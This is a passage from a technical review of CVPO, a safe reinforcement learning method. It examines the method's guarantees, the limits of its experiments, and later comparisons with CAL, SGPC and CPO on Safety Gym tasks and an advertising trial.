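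Protecting against more bad fits requires smaller updates, and therefore more training steps and data. The worst-case divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, so tolerating ten bad fits would require an ε of about a hundredth of ε2. Liu and colleagues consider protection against one or two enough in practice, because maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true distribution as the sample grows. That argument assumes the network can represent q. In the obstacle example, a Gaussian could not match q however many actions CVPO sampled.

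### From the proofs to the running algorithm

The propositions describe exact steps, but the running algorithm works from samples and learned estimates. For instance, its KL limits apply to an average over replayed states, while Proposition 2 depends on the worst state, which may well be rare. Under a limit of 0.001, a policy could go from choosing evenly between two actions to choosing one of them 96 percent of the time, if this happened in only one state in a thousand. A batch of 300 states would miss such a state about three times in four, and the M-step would then not directly limit the policy's change in that state.

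Sampling actions leaves similar gaps. If 1 percent of the policy's actions in some state are dangerous, a sample of 32 will contain none of them about 72 percent of the time. Such a sample gives the E-step no evidence of the danger, although samples from other states and later batches may.

Errors in the cost critic are probably more serious, because they need not average out. If the critic consistently estimates cost at 80 percent of its true value, a limit of 25 per episode in effect becomes about 31. The E-step also favours actions with low predicted cost, including some whose cost the critic has underestimated. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, identify underestimated costs and exploration that ignores cost as the two main reasons off-policy methods break their limits. They have the critics predict a range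 of possible costs and discard the lowest predictions. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimation as a key cause of violations during training, and adds an artificial cost near states that the agent has recorded as unsafe.

Both papers propose other algorithms, but the same problem should affect CVPO, because it ranks actions by Q_r − λQ_c and trains its cost critic without such a correction. Liu and colleagues named better estimates of future violations as an important topic for further work.

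## What the experiments and later comparisons show

Critic errors and sampling weaken CVPO's guarantees, so the case for the method rests largely on how it performs. Liu and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, with ten random seeds per method. One was the circle-driving task, Car-Circle. The other four came from two button-reaching tasks, Goal and Button, each run with a simple Point robot and with a car. Goal has only fixed obstacles, and Button adds moving ones.

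The off-policy baselines were SAC-Lag, DDPG-Lag and TD3-Lag, which add a PID-controlled λ to three standard algorithms. They used the same network sizes, critic updates and discount factor as CVPO. The on-policy baselines were CPO and two Lagrangian methods, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag. Liu and colleagues also trained TRPO without a cost limit, to see how much reward an agent could earn by ignoring safety.

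CVPO kept to the safety limit better than the off-policy baselines while earning high reward. Among the on-policy methods, CPO broke the limit on the Goal and Button tasks, and PPO-Lag earned little reward and varied widely between runs. CVPO earned about as much reward as unconstrained TRPO and had far fewer violations than the safe on-policy methods.

These tasks were easier than the standard ones. To speed up training, Liu and colleagues lengthened the simulation's time steps and shortened the episodes. In the Goal tasks they also fixed the positions of the buttons and obstacles, which the original Safety Gym places at random in every episode, so an agent could learn one layout without learning to navigate new ones. The changes applied to every method, so they don't obviously favour CVPO, but the results may not carry over to the standard tasks. Liu and colleagues write that CVPO also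 works on those tasks, though it may need other settings and much longer training.

### Where the savings come from

CVPO reached the same reward as the on-policy baselines with 100 to 1,000 times fewer cumulative violations, the most striking result in the CVPO paper. This ratio applies only to those baselines, and it measures violations, not interactions with the environment. Liu and colleagues make the same comparison in their list of contributions, where they claim "up to 1000 times better sample efficiency than on-policy baselines".

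Much of the saving probably comes from the replay buffer. Suppose an on-policy agent needs 50 times as many steps as an off-policy one to learn a task, and violates the limit four times as often per step. It then accumulates 200 times as many violations, but only the factor of four comes from behaving less safely. On their conference poster, Liu and colleagues attribute CVPO's sample efficiency to its being off-policy.

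SAC-Lag, DDPG-Lag and TD3-Lag also reuse old data, so comparing CVPO with them is a better test of CVPO's two steps. Liu and colleagues give no similar ratio for these methods, but they report that CVPO had lower costs and steadier training.

Even this comparison may overstate CVPO's advantage, because the three baselines used in 2022 adjusted λ using the cost critic's estimates instead of the costs the agent had actually incurred. Using the measured costs would not have required variational inference. In the notes to their original code, Liu and colleagues mention studies in which measured costs made λ more stable, but say they had not tried this. They later adopted it for the Lagrangian methods in FSRL, the library that replaced the original code, and explain in its documentation that the older approach "may result in poor performance".

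### The claim of state-wise safety

Liu and colleagues plotted the spread of each method's costs over the last fifth of training. CVPO's third quartile was below the limit, so at least three quarters of its recorded costs were within it. They conclude that CVPO satisfies the constraint "state-wise, rather than in expectation", because the E-step solves for the best action distribution in each sampled state.

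The plot cannot establish this because it shows costs for whole episodes, not how much risk the agent takes in any particular state. A method that limits only the expected cost would produce the same plot if its average cost were far enough below the limit.

The E-step's cost limit also applies to the average over the batch, not to each state. With ε1 = 2.5, a batch meets the limit if half its states have a predicted cost of 0.5 and the other half 4.5. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues describe a variant that solves for λ and η separately in each state. They preferred the batch version because the variant needs more computation and is more sensitive to errors in the critics. The algorithm they tested therefore constrains cost in expectation, like its baselines.

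### Computing cost and the CPO baseline

CVPO needs fewer interactions with the environment but computes more slowly. The FSRL team, led by Zuxin Liu and Zijian Guo, reports that its version of CVPO trains five times faster than the original. Some of the speed-up may come from FSRL's default settings, which require less computation per update.

FSRL's developers also question one of the 2022 baselines, CPO. They note that the CPO implementation released with Safety Gym fails to satisfy constraints, so many papers that used it may also report that CPO fails. With their own implementation and suitable settings, they found that CPO met the limit in most tasks.

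Liu and colleagues may have used OpenAI's implementation of CPO in 2022, though this is not certain. Their original code contains only the off-policy baselines and refers readers to OpenAI's Safety Gym agents for others, which suggests that their CPO came from there. If so, its failures on the Goal and Button tasks may have come from the implementation and not, as they supposed, from CPO's approximations. This would weaken their main experimental argument for solving the E-step without a neural network, but it would not affect the comparisons with TRPO-Lag, PPO-Lag or the off-policy methods.

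### CAL and underestimated costs

Two later papers compare CVPO with the methods they propose. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that off-policy Lagrangian methods exceed their cost limits largely because they underestimate cost. Choosing actions with low predicted cost favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, even if its errors average zero. The critic then uses those estimates as training targets for earlier states, so the error can accumulate.

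To check this, Wu and colleagues compared a SAC-Lag agent's cost estimates with the costs it incurred over 100 test episodes. In both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated cost and the agent satisfied the constraint poorly.

Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains four or six cost critics and estimates cost as their average plus a multiple, usually 0.5, of their standard deviation. For example, if four critics predict 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2, the average is 2.6 but CAL uses about 2.8, so it would treat the policy as unsafe under a limit of 2.7. CAL also raises the effective λ in proportion to the current predicted violation, much like the proportional term in PID control. When Wu and colleagues removed the standard-deviation term, violations rose significantly, and on two tasks the agent never settled within the limit.

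In CVPO's E-step, this bias should be milder. Suppose two actions earn the same reward and both truly cost 3, but the critic independently estimates each cost as 2 or 4 with equal chance. A policy that always takes the action with the lower estimate has an average predicted cost of 2.5. With λ/η = 0.5, the E-step gives that action only 73 percent of the probability when the estimates differ, so the average predicted cost is about 2.77. The trust region limits the bias without removing it. CVPO also sets λ entirely from the critic's estimates, so measured costs cannot correct it directly. Wu and colleagues did not measure the bias in CVPO, and its size there is unknown.

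Wu and colleagues compared CAL with CVPO and two other off-policy methods, using six seeds, on tasks from Safety Gym and on simulated robots with speed limits. They report that CAL clearly outperformed the others on every task when data were limited. The conditions were reasonable for CVPO, because the Safety Gym tasks included the changes that Liu and colleagues had made, and Wu and colleagues tuned CVPO for the speed-limit tasks, which the CVPO paper had not covered.

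However, CAL updated its networks far more often than CVPO. On most tasks it made 20 updates per environment step, while CVPO made 0.5 on the speed-limit tasks. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the baselines more updates on two tasks, which improved their rewards but not their constraint satisfaction. Extra computation may thus explain part of CAL's advantage in reward, but probably not its advantage in safety.

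Wu and colleagues also ran a four-week trial on a real advertising platform, with 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records. The agent set bids to maximise advertisers' total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. It could update its policy only once a week, from stored data. The trial included WCSAC, a version of SAC-Lag that guards against unusually high costs, and CUP, an on-policy method that improves reward and then moves the policy back towards the limit. The results for the fourth week were:

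| Method | Payments (normalised) | Missed return targets |
|---|---|---|
| CAL | 226.4 | 17.3% |
| CUP | 95.8 | 19.5% |
| SAC-PIDLag | 58.2 | 23.1% |
| CVPO | 51.1 | 20.5% |
| WCSAC | 25.6 | 22.7% |

CVPO missed fewer targets than SAC-PIDLag, the PID-controlled version of SAC, but brought in slightly less money. CAL and CUP did better than CVPO on both measures. The payment gaps are hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues normalised the amounts to protect commercial data. WCSAC's third-week payments are reported as exactly zero, which suggests that the normalisation subtracted a baseline. If so, CAL did not necessarily bring in four times as much as CVPO. This was also a single trial of a task very different from robot control, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would rank elsewhere.

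### SGPC and tighter limits

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, November 2026) made a broader comparison, testing CVPO on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer version of Safety Gym. Five tasks involve walking or running robots with a speed limit. The other three are navigation tasks that place objects at random, unlike the fixed courses in the CVPO paper's Goal tasks. Each method trained with five seeds and then ran 500 test episodes. The paper also repeated four of the tasks with lower cost limits.

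Their own method, SGPC, adds a correction to the Lagrangian method. When the cost critic predicts that the policy's action in a sampled state will break the limit, SGPC tries small random changes to the action. If any of these has a lower predicted violation, SGPC picks one and pulls the policy towards it. Like CVPO, it uses critics to find better actions and trains the policy to imitate them. But SGPC checks the limit in each sampled state, an approach that Liu and colleagues rejected for CVPO. It also adjusts the critic's estimates using recently measured costs.

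The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost exceeded the limit. SAC-PID and TD3-PID use PID control, while SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag here use the plain Lagrangian update.

| Method | Limit 25 (8 tasks) | Limit 15 (4 tasks) | Limit 5 (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| TD3-Lag | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SAC-PID | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| TD3-PID | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| CVPO | 1 | 2 | 1 |
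| SAC-SGPC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TD3-SGPC | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CVPO exceeded the standard cost limit of 25 on only one task, a button task where its average cost was 25.1. SAC-Lag averaged 195.3 on its worst task. These results fairly strongly support the claim that CVPO stays within its cost limit better than Lagrangian methods do, because Liu, Zhang and Cong had no stake in CVPO's success. They also used FSRL's implementation of CVPO, whose default E-step is weaker than the one in the CVPO paper.

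At a cost limit of 15, CVPO did no better than SAC-Lag and worse than SAC-PID. Its average cost on the four-legged Ant robot was 24.6, compared with 10.7 on the same task under the looser limit of 25. A tighter limit should not raise cost, so with five seeds some of these differences are probably noise.

The results are also evidence against state-wise safety. On Point-Goal with a cost limit of 25, CVPO's average cost was 24.9, just under the limit, but the standard deviation was 25.3. Because costs cannot be negative, a spread that wide means some episodes had costs above 50, twice the limit.

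CVPO's rewards varied by task. It earned the most of any off-policy method on Point-Goal and on the one-legged Hopper. On the Humanoid robot it earned 3,006, while the other off-policy methods earned between about 5,700 and 6,100. SAC-Lag earned 5,974 there at an average cost of 0.5, compared with CVPO's 2.1, so caution does not explain CVPO's lower reward. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SAC-PID also earned more than CVPO at a lower cost. CVPO seems to have learned these tasks less well. Liu, Zhang and Cong matched its episode length, number of steps and update frequency to the other methods but describe no further tuning, so better settings might narrow the gap.

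SGPC was clearly safer than CVPO. Both versions had lower average costs on all eight tasks at the standard limit, although lower cost is not an advantage in itself once an agent is within the limit. SAC-SGPC earned more reward than CVPO on four of the tasks, including Humanoid, and less on Hopper and the three navigation tasks. On the navigation tasks, CVPO's cost was just below or slightly above the limit, while SAC-SGPC's was little more than half the limit.

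Liu, Zhang and Cong also tested CPO, using the implementation in the OmniSafe library. With the same amount of data as CVPO, CPO exceeded the limit of 25 on six of the eight tasks. On Point-Goal it earned 7.1, compared with 26.8 for CVPO. These results support CVPO's advantage over CPO when data are scarce, and they don't rely on the Safety Gym code that FSRL's developers criticised. They don't show which method would do better with unlimited data, because CPO was still improving on several tasks when training stopped.

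### Extensions

Researchers have also applied variational inference to related safety problems. *Constraint-conditioned Policy Optimization For Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses it to train a single agent that can adapt to different cost limits, whereas CVPO must be retrained for each new limit. Other work applies inference to offline training, where the agent learns from a fixed set of data. The agent then incurs no cost while learning, but it cannot test whether its critics have underestimated the cost of an unfamiliar action.
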